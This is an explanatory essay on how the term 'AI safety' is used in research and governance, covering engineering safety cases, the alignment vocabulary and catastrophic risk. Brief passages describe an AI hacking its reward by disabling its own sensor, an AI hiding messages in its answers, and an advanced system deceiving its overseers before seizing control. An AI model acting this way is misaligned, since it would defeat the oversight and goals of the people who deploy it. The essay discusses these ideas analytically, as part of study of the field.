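# What "AI Safety" Covers: The Meanings of the Term in Research and Governance

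## Where the phrase "AI safety" comes from

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm. People who use the term agree on this but disagree about which harms it covers. David Krueger gives an example in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* from the UK's AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, where he was a founding research director. Krueger belongs to a community that uses "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing AI from causing human extinction. The institute's other research director, Yarin Gal, also called himself an AI safety researcher, but not an "AI existential safety" researcher.

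### Basic terms

Harm is damage to people or to what they value, such as an injury, a lost job or a leaked medical record. A hazard is a source of possible harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, makes the same distinction in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, calling actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards".

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. A one-in-a-hundred chance of injuring a hundred people then counts the same as the certainty of injuring one, since each comes to one expected injury. People who accept this calculation can still disagree greatly about AI, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented event, such as human extinction, from past cases.

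An accident is harm that nobody intended, while misuse is harm that a person brings about on purpose. It is an accident if a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug, and misuse if a poisoner asks the chatbot for a lethal dose and gets it. Usage varies a little, though, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) also counts bad medical advice in ordinary use as a kind of misuse.

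General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, uses this description for the subject of the International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review supported by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model loses the label as more capable ones appear.

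### From Friendly AI to AI safety

In the 2000s, the people most worried about advanced AI called their subject "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used the term in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* to mean "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the work. The definition concerned behaviour and left open what would go on inside the machine. Designers could not, however, rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such measures would fail in the long run, and Yudkowsky thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. The ambiguity between everyday and ultimate harm is older than the phrase "AI safety". Yudkowsky wrote that the future of humanity was at stake,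 but his definition also covered a city's traffic controller, which is Friendly if it directs cars in whatever way produces the fewest accidents.

The Singularity Institute came to describe its main approach as promoting AI whose benevolent motivations would stay stable while the system improved itself.

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a new field called "AI Safety Engineering". He offered it as an alternative to machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that reason about right and wrong. He argued that ethical norms differ between people, so no single code could satisfy everyone, and that a machine with human-like moral performance would sometimes act immorally, as humans do. He preferred machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding".

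Much of his chapter concerns confinement, which means keeping a very capable AI in a sealed environment and controlling what passes in and out. One proposal was to ask it only "safe questions", whose answers a person could find unaided. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, could ask the AI which to test first. A bad answer would delay the cure by three years but not prevent its discovery, and it would be hard to hide a message in an answer that is only one bit long. He also set a much harder "grand challenge", which was to develop a system that redesigns itself over thousands of generations and can produce a proof of its safety at each one.

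In MIRI's interview *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy compared AI safety engineering to product design, where "your only concern is product liability". He had used stronger language in an earlier chapter, which warned that machines with general intelligence could make humankind unnecessary and vulnerable to extinction. The new field had no settled method. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox rejected proposals to constrain what AIs do and wanted to build systems around human values instead.

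Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the subject to a mass audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it "the control problem", meaning how to create controls so that an intelligence far beyond the human level benefits humanity. Part of his case was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's capability and its goals are independent. If so, a more capable machine won't necessarily have better goals. The University of Oxford's impact case study *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* puts sales at over 250,000 copies, in 31 languages, and credits the book with helping to turn AI safety into a field for philanthropy. Oxford wrote the study for a national exercise that grades universities on their influence, so it had an incentive to overstate the book's effect. The funding is easier to verify. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had committed about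 $115 million since 2015 to projects on potential risks from advanced AI.

The label was spreading by then, though unevenly. In *From the New Yorker*, the Future of Life Institute (2015) credited its conference in Puerto Rico that January with helping to launch an "AI safety research initiative" backed by Elon Musk. But *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter with nearly 7,000 signatories, does not use the word "safety" in its title.

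### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave machine learning researchers their own agenda, with five problems to study by experiment. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended harm that can result from a badly designed system. It illustrated the problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

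A designer can give the robot the wrong objective:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and nothing in its objective mentions vases.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess disables its own vision.

Or the designer knows the right objective but cannot afford to check it often:

- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep a stray phone, yet it can only rarely ask people whether they have lost something.

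Or the objective is fine and the trouble comes from learning:

- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: a robot that learned its job on factory floors should not bring the same harsh cleaning materials into an office.

Amodei and colleagues used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents, and said that public discussion often used the term this way. They saw no need to invoke superintelligent agents, and thought that doing so could lead to needlessly speculative argument. Near the end of the paper, they included privacy, fairness, security and abuse in a list of "related problems" and called research on these urgent, but did not count them among their own five problems.

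Later writers have placed this paper in different histories. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) treats it as the landmark of a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any kind of problem. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, similarly read it as a technical version of concerns that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had raised. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed work, instead places AI safety within the older study of technological and system safety. Krueger's explanation is more political, as he sees the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make work on existential risk respectable by adding problems such as "making self-driving cars not crash".

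The paper's text partly supports each of them. Its examples are mundane and its methods come from ordinary machine learning, but it also calls for an approach to safety that would stay relevant as systems grew more powerful. Krueger's account of the motive is an insider's recollection that the paper itself does not confirm.

### The rise of "alignment"

As the meaning of "AI safety" widened, the term became less useful to people who worried mainly about human extinction, and many of them began using "alignment" instead. In this sense, alignment is the problem of keeping a very capable system from pursuing goals that conflict with its creators' goals or humanity's interests.

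It is unclear who coined the term "AI alignment." A contributor to the online forum LessWrong, in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, traces it to "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In another thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined?*, a participant says they asked Russell in person and he said he had not coined it. MIRI also used "Aligning Superintelligence" in the title of a research agenda in 2014. "Alignment" became popular in 2018, with Rohin Shah's newsletter in April and the opening of the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, in July. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* followed in October 2020. A year later, Krueger noted in a doctoral thesis that "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work on existential risk. But one participant in the LessWrong discussion,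 who taught the subject to economics students at Smith College, kept "AI safety" because newcomers understood it more easily.

"Alignment" and "safety" differ in meaning. A chatbot that helps its user forge documents is aligned with that user but harmful to other people. A program with bad goals may do no damage if it has no means of acting on them. In casual use, though, the two labels have swapped connotations. Krueger quotes a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. According to Krueger, "AI safety" is again shorthand for work on existential risk, though it also still covers a broader set of concerns.

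### AI ethics and "trust and safety"

Researchers who studied discrimination and accountability had little part in this. Their two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formation of both AI ethics and AI safety to the mid-2010s, when organisations began to adopt AI. Ethics researchers focused on principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, and gave special weight to the experience of the people a system affects.

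Roytburg and Miller trace the intellectual roots of AI ethics researchers to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. They write that a safety researcher faced with a harmful system tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look for old inequities that the system encodes and spreads. The two groups have since quarrelled over priorities, and they seldom write together. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

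Internet companies, meanwhile, had been using "safety" in another sense. The auction site eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" in 1999, as Cryst, Grossman and colleagues recount in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. The program included customer support and escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the sale is complete. "Trust" meant trust among users and between users and the company, and "safety" meant keeping users safe. In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team that looked for fraud. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, attributes the rise of this work to corporate pressures as eBay outgrew its startup stage. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, the term emerged between 1999 and 2010 and now covers the teams that protect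 users from "harmful and unwanted experiences".

Among those experiences, Cryst and colleagues name child exploitation, intimate images shared without consent, self-harm, terrorism, hate speech, fraud and misinformation. To a content moderator, "unsafe" may mean pornographic or racist. These harms can occur without any malfunction. When someone sends a threat through a messaging app, the app is working as its makers intended, so the case falls well outside the accidents that the 2016 paper describes.

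### How the vocabularies met

Moderators and AI researchers could each use the word "safety" without confusion while people wrote the text that platforms carried. The two uses began to overlap when chatbots, which write text themselves, became popular after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A chatbot's racist answer is both content for a moderator to block and behaviour for an engineer to train away. Amodei and colleagues had raised the possibility in 2016 of a language model that outputs offensive text while confident that nothing is wrong with it.

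The remedies also overlapped. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers can use this to discourage both slurs and instructions for making a nerve agent. Lin and colleagues list the technique alongside content moderation filters, which platforms already used, as ways of aligning AI with human values. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes safety evaluations that might test a model for hate speech or for help with dangerous chemicals. A single "safety score" can therefore combine results for very different harms, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean progress on the harm a reader has in mind.

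Governments took up the term in 2023, when the UK held its AI Safety Summit and the first state safety institutes followed. The countries at that summit supply the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Lin and colleagues point out that safety in the report's 2025 edition includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". Official usage now treated misuse as part of AI safety, whereas in 2016 it had been a related topic.

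People use the term "AI safety" in four ways today. In the engineering conception, it means using the methods of safety engineering to keep the risk of harm from a particular system, in a particular use, at an acceptable level. In the catastrophic conception, it means preventing very large or irreversible harm, mainly from advanced future systems. The broad conception, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend under the name "The Safety Conception", covers all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. Others increasingly treat AI safety as security, meaning the protection of AI systems, the public or the state against deliberate attack or misuse.

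## Safety as an engineering property

Engineers who design aircraft, reactors and medical devices had a working definition of safety long before anyone applied the word to AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It defines harm as damage to property, the environment or people's health, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society.

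A product that is safe in this sense can still hurt somebody. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to take "safe" to mean "protected from all hazards", and advise writers of standards to say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Ibrahim Habli is a safety engineer at the University of York, and he takes the phrase "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" from the first edition of the ISO/IEC guide. His important addition is "use", because nobody can judge the safety of a diagnostic program, for example, without knowing how it is used. For Habli, its use includes the scanner that supplies its data, the doctor who may or may not notice its biases, and the manager who relies on it because the hospital is short of staff.

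### A worked example

Suppose a hospital buys software that sorts chest scans into "urgent" and "routine" so that doctors read the urgent ones first. The numbers in this example are invented, but the five steps come from the ISO/IEC guide.

1. Identify the users and everyone else the product affects. Here they are the doctors and the patients, including children, whose scans look different from adults' scans.
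2. Identify the intended use and the misuse that a supplier could reasonably foresee. The hospital wants the software to order a queue, but a tired doctor may treat "routine" as a diagnosis.
3. Identify the hazards. The main one is that the software labels an urgent scan "routine", and a patient with a collapsed lung waits all night.
4. Estimate the risk and decide whether it is tolerable. The hospital takes 20,000 scans a year, of which 1%, or 200, are urgent. The software misses 5% of those, which makes ten patients. One in ten of them suffers serious harm from the delay, so the hospital should expect one serious harm a year. After talking to patients and its regulator, it has decided to tolerate no more than one in five years, or 0.2 a year. The risk is too high.
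5. Reduce the risk until it is tolerable.

The guide puts design changes first among the ways to reduce risk, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. The hospital first changes the queue so that no scan waits more than four hours, which cuts the share of missed patients who are seriously harmed from one in ten to one in fifty. It then asks a nurse to check on patients with "routine" scans, and the nurse catches half of the software's misses. Finally, it puts up a notice that "routine" is not a diagnosis, but assumes no benefit from it.

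| Situation | Urgent scans missed per year | Missed patients seriously harmed | Serious harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software as delivered | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| With the four-hour limit | 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.2 |
| With the nurse's check as well | 5 | 1 in 50 | 0.1 |
| Same measures in an emergency department | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The last row shows a department with the same number of scans, 10% of them urgent. The software and its error rate are the same, but the risk is ten times as high and well over the limit.

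Reducing a risk below the limit isn't always enough. British regulators use a principle called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If a cheap alarm would halve the remaining risk, the hospital should buy it.

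Engineers also grade how dependable a protective function has to be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces a scale of "safety integrity levels". The lowest level allows a function to fail at most once in every ten times it is needed, and the highest at most once in ten thousand. The nurse's check, which misses half the cases, would not reach the lowest level.

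### Who sets the limit

Engineering methods cannot determine the figure of 0.2. Habli calls the acceptability of risk a social notion and wants the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, to help decide what level is acceptable.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, use this point to criticise AI companies. They argue that no public body has settled how much risk from AI is tolerable, and that companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own limits instead. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. However, Starr also recommended a limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in routine living. This suggests that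 even someone who believes technologists should only measure risk can find it hard to avoid judging how much is acceptable.

General-purpose AI makes every step harder. The hospital knew what its software was for, but Habli points out that developers of general-purpose models often avoid naming a purpose. A hospital that adapts such a model also usually cannot inspect it or the data behind it, so its 5% figure would be closer to a guess.

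### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The hospital's safety case would include the limit, a list of the hazards, and evidence that the software misses only 5% of urgent scans and that the four-hour rule holds on a busy night.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. A fire at the Windscale reactor site in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, traces the requirement for them to the licences that nuclear plants need under a 1965 Act. Other industries followed, usually after fatal accidents. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and started the work that led to safety reports for major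 onshore hazards. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

Peter Wilkinson, then an offshore safety official in Australia, describes a system in which the operator writes the safety case, because it knows the plant best and creates the risk. An independent regulator then challenges the case and can stop the operation. He thinks most of the benefit comes from writing the case. While preparing its case, one oil company realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this.

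A safety case can also hide a danger. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the RAF had left the aircraft's safety case to the manufacturers. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods knew that it existed, and 40% of the risks in it had not been properly resolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety". He still considers safety cases invaluable, but wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would stop assuming that the system was safe.

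Since 2024, researchers and companies have been writing safety cases, or sketches of them, for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues object that most of these safety cases are started only once the model is finished, and that they argue the model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they base their safety case on decisions made throughout the design and update it until the aircraft is retired. Khlaaf and Myers West are harsher, calling the AI industry's use of the term "safety revisionism", partly because a claim such as "this model will not cause large-scale catastrophe" includes no number that can be checked against a limit.

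Both criticisms are fair, but the demand for numbers may be impossible to meet. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as frontier models.

### Concept creep

If safety engineers used the word "safety" first, other uses look like departures from theirs. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes these departures using "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for how concepts of harm gradually widen. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate and repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. The concept crept horizontally, to new kinds of case, when people applied it to adults at work, and vertically, to milder cases, when they applied it to acts that were unintended or happened once.

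Fearnley and Habli take the safety-engineering definition as their baseline and give three reasons. Many researchers already present AI safety as an extension of safety engineering. Industrial standards with legal weight, such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems, build on the same definition. Safety engineers also broadly agree on what the word means, so one can measure later changes against that meaning.

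They find horizontal creep in two directions, towards systemic injustice and towards existential risk. As an example of the first, a discussion paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit counted bias, unfairness and labour market disruption among the harms by which to assess AI. With existential risk, the worry is that a very capable system escapes human control.

The vertical creep concerns mental health. Safety engineers have long counted trauma and other severe psychological injury as harm, and they study how a cluttered cockpit overloads a pilot. AI researchers now also count low mood, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot, and some have proposed a "mental health" benchmark for language models. Fearnley and Habli see the same tendency in the EU's ban on certain manipulative systems that cause psychological harm. They attribute much of the creep to the technology, since people can form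 relationships with chatbots that they could not form with a reactor's control software.

They list both good and bad effects of the change but decline to judge it overall. People who look for more kinds of harm find more harms and see how they interact. Safety cases might also improve, because a developer who can no longer assume that "harm" means physical injury has to say which harms the case covers.

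One drawback of defining safety broadly is that the term becomes overloaded. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas remarked that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and find work for laid-off workers. Broadening the term also causes conflict between factions, since some researchers resent the addition of injustice and others resent the addition of existential risk. A developer may also pass off a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing".

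The benefit to safety cases is the least certain of these effects. A wide meaning of "safety" gives honest developers a reason to be specific, but it also lets careless ones write "safe" without saying which harms they have checked.

### Is safety engineering the right baseline?

"Creep" suggests that one concept grew. This fits the history of existential risk poorly, because people discussed that risk under the name "Friendly AI" before they called it "safety". Fearnley and Habli partly concede this in a footnote, saying they also compare safety in general with AI safety in particular. Their evidence is selected quotations from governments, institutes and researchers, and they don't count how usage changed over time.

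Calling human extinction a new kind of harm is also odd, since an event that kills everyone damages human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk includes the loss of human autonomy and of the capacity to create value. Those losses would be a new kind of harm, but they are only part of what people fear.

Safety engineers don't all share the baseline definition either. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is one of the field's best-known figures. Rising and Leveson (2018) define safety as freedom from "undesired and unplanned loss events". *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) teaches a method of hazard analysis that starts from the losses a system's stakeholders want to avoid. A passage that the Eclipse Foundation quotes from the handbook includes damage to reputation and leaks of sensitive information among these losses. A leaked medical record is therefore a safety matter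 for Leveson, though it falls outside the ISO/IEC definition unless it damages someone's health or property. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the handbook's method to frontier AI.

Leveson doubts the older tools as well as the older definition. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) writes that most of these tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete.

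The entry for "safety" in Electropedia, the IEC's official vocabulary, notes that the word's meaning may change gradually or completely when it is combined with other words, as in "safety belt". "AI safety" could be another such combination. Habli, who helped set the narrow baseline in 2025, argued in 2024 that AI safety should cover harms from social bias to physical accidents, while keeping the specialist methods for physical and psychological harm.

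Safety engineering is a better baseline for AI safety's methods than for its scope. Safety engineers agree that one should specify how a system will be used, identify the hazards and justify the remaining risk, but they agree much less about which harms count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering at all.

### What the research papers are about

Some evidence supports Fearnley and Habli's first reason, that AI safety already extends safety engineering. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023. Each paper's title, abstract or keywords had to combine a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following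 references from 11 influential papers. They then read these and kept 383.

They sorted the papers by the type of risk addressed. From most common to least, the types were:

- noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails on a corrupted image
- lack of monitoring, including systems whose workings nobody can inspect
- misspecification, where designers misunderstand what the system is for
- lack of control enforcement, including goals that conflict with human preferences
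- unsafe exploration during learning
- adversarial attacks, such as images altered to fool a classifier
- changing conditions that no longer match the training data
- undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own reward

The few papers directly about existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the recent focus on this risk may have overshadowed "decades of engineering and technical progress" on reliable systems.

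Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method favoured reliability research. Engineers use "robust" to mean resistant to noise, so a search for the word will find papers about noise. The review also left out online forums and most unpublished papers, where researchers who worry about existential risk do much of their writing, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. It also excluded papers tied to one narrow field of application, which are the closest to a safety engineer's work. The review shows that a large body of reliability research exists and that its contributors give safety as a motive. It collected no data on public attention or money, so it can't show whether existential risk has overshadowed that research.

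### Models or uses

The hospital's software was acceptable in one department and unacceptable in another. *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues more generally that safety depends on the context in which a model is used. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a harmful link and tricks them into opening it. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model that wrote the email has no access to, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, in this case in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

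They allow exceptions. For example, a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because such images are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They also limit the argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents.

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, took a similar view in February 2025 in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*. He argued that nobody talks about "laptop safety" because a laptop is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it. He preferred the term "responsible AI", which puts the duty on the people who build and use applications. He also hoped the new term would speed up AI development, which he thought the 2023 summit had slowed in Europe.

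Ng weakens his own case by granting that an aeroplane can be unsafe even with a skilled pilot, because of how its makers built it. AI models can have such faults too. If software misses urgent scans, careful doctors can only partly make up for the defect. The comparison with a laptop works best when a model does what its user asks and the user means harm.

Some abilities may be dangerous in almost any setting. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that a blanket rule doesn't help, because it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it. One candidate for intervention in the model is its ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Feakins and colleagues treat this ability as a hazardous event of the model itself, to be addressed from the choice of training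 data onwards. The ISO/IEC order of priority supports their approach. If a developer can remove a hazard in the design, thousands of users don't each have to guard against it.

Khlaaf and Myers West are equally committed to safety engineering, but they disagree. They hold that no one can assess "general" safety, and point out that aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements rather than approving vehicles in general.

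Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that information about biological weapons was already on the internet, and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology, they said, so a model could be sure of not helping only if it refused all bioengineering requests. This argument is persuasive for a model that answers one question at a time, but weaker for an AI agent that carries out a long task, because the agent has more evidence of the attacker's purpose and can do more of the attacker's work. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this, since they wanted testers to give early warning of systems that could automate a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces.

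If a dangerous ability counts as a hazard, someone still has to estimate the risk, and the arithmetic of the hospital example doesn't work for an existential catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of such a catastrophe would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem because it allows a developer to stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they gain. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss, so ALARP can help only if people first agree to put a finite value on human survival or to ignore probabilities below a certain size.

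## Safety as the prevention of catastrophe

Many AI researchers see the catastrophes that engineers' calculations cannot handle as the main reason to study safety. In this catastrophic conception, AI safety means preventing very large or irreversible harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this conception even in the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which starts with a wider one. The article first mentions accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then says the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks". They also find it in an introduction to the subject by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Ngo begins with the worry that AIs will pursue goals that conflict with ours and leave humanity only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

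### What counts as a catastrophe

People who use the word this way often do not clearly distinguish catastrophic from existential harm. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be catastrophic, but the survivors could rebuild. An existential catastrophe is one that humanity never recovers from. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in counting both extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, which need not kill anyone.

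Even the word "extinction" is ambiguous. Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on AI safety and now criticises the field, told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that some writers on existential risk count our post-human descendants as "humanity". By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without humanity going extinct.

Defining safety this way also confuses the size of a harm with its timing. A chatbot available today could contribute to a catastrophe by helping a terrorist make a virus, while a far more advanced system could unfairly reject a job applicant. Future harms may also be close. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months".

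Catastrophic risks can also be divided into misuse and accidents. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that discussion of AI risk has largely focused on two scenarios. In one, people deliberately use AI for cyberattacks or new bioweapons. In the other, a system with the wrong goals acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. The remedies can conflict, since a perfectly obedient model would never seize power on its own but would also obey a terrorist.

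The distinctions cut across one another, as four invented cases show:

| Case | Scale | System | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a current chatbot to make a virus that kills ten million people | Catastrophic | Present | Misuse |
| Existing trading programs set off a worldwide financial collapse | Catastrophic | Present | Accident |
| A dictator uses advanced AI to make his rule global and permanent | Existential | Future | Misuse |
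| An advanced system takes control and nobody can regain it | Existential | Future | Accident |

Most people in this tradition have the last case in mind, and much of the argument for this conception of safety fits that case better than the other three.

### The case for reserving the word

The argument for keeping "AI safety" for such risks has four premises:

1. The harm may be irreversible.
2. Its scale outweighs the uncertainty about it.
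3. Markets and courts will not correct it in time.
4. Few people work on it.

Safety engineers have learned much of what they know from disasters. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases because of the Piper Alpha fire, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) summarises and criticises the similar argument that people must prevent this danger rather than react to it, because a superintelligence would respond too quickly and cleverly for anyone to beat.

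Smaller harms can be permanent too. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, discussing a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Around the time of the UK's 2023 summit, Harris asked, "is that not existential for her?" The death of a patient whose urgent scan was missed by software is also permanent. One reply is that other people can still sue the hospital, fix the software and save the next patient. This is a good reply, but it separates only existential harm from smaller harms, since many people would also survive to learn from a disaster that killed a hundred thousand. Irreversibility therefore supports a narrower meaning of safety than people who appeal to it usually adopt.

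The premise about scale rests on multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of people who would die. There are about eight billion people, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, and even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to eight thousand. Counting future generations would make both figures larger.

The trouble is that when the stakes are this high, the probability hardly matters, so anyone who can describe a way for humanity to die can argue that preventing it matters more than addressing a harm that is happening now. Kasirzadeh notes that the data for such estimates can be scarce or unreliable. Advocates answer that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano says that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looks "more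 like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". A risk that large would justify precautions without any appeal to astronomical stakes, just as a 10% chance of crashing is reason enough not to board a plane. But this argument depends on the 10% figure, which is one well-informed person's judgement, and someone who puts the risk near zero can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion.

Markets and courts normally give companies a reason to be careful, since a company whose software injures patients pays damages and loses customers. But no company could pay for ten million deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damages exceed everything the company owns. Competition makes matters worse, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that give it up. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he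 wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of irreversible loss of control "to an acceptable level" (quoted in Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

However, markets and courts fail the victims of small harms as well. A woman rejected by a biased hiring program may never find out why, so she can't sue, and the employer may be happy with the program. Wang points out that such systems harm marginalised groups while working as usual. The reply is that a court or a parliament can still correct such a wrong years later, at least in part. For extinction, this reply only repeats the first premise. For a catastrophe that people survive, the limit on what a company can pay is a separate reason to make rules in advance, and I think an underrated one.

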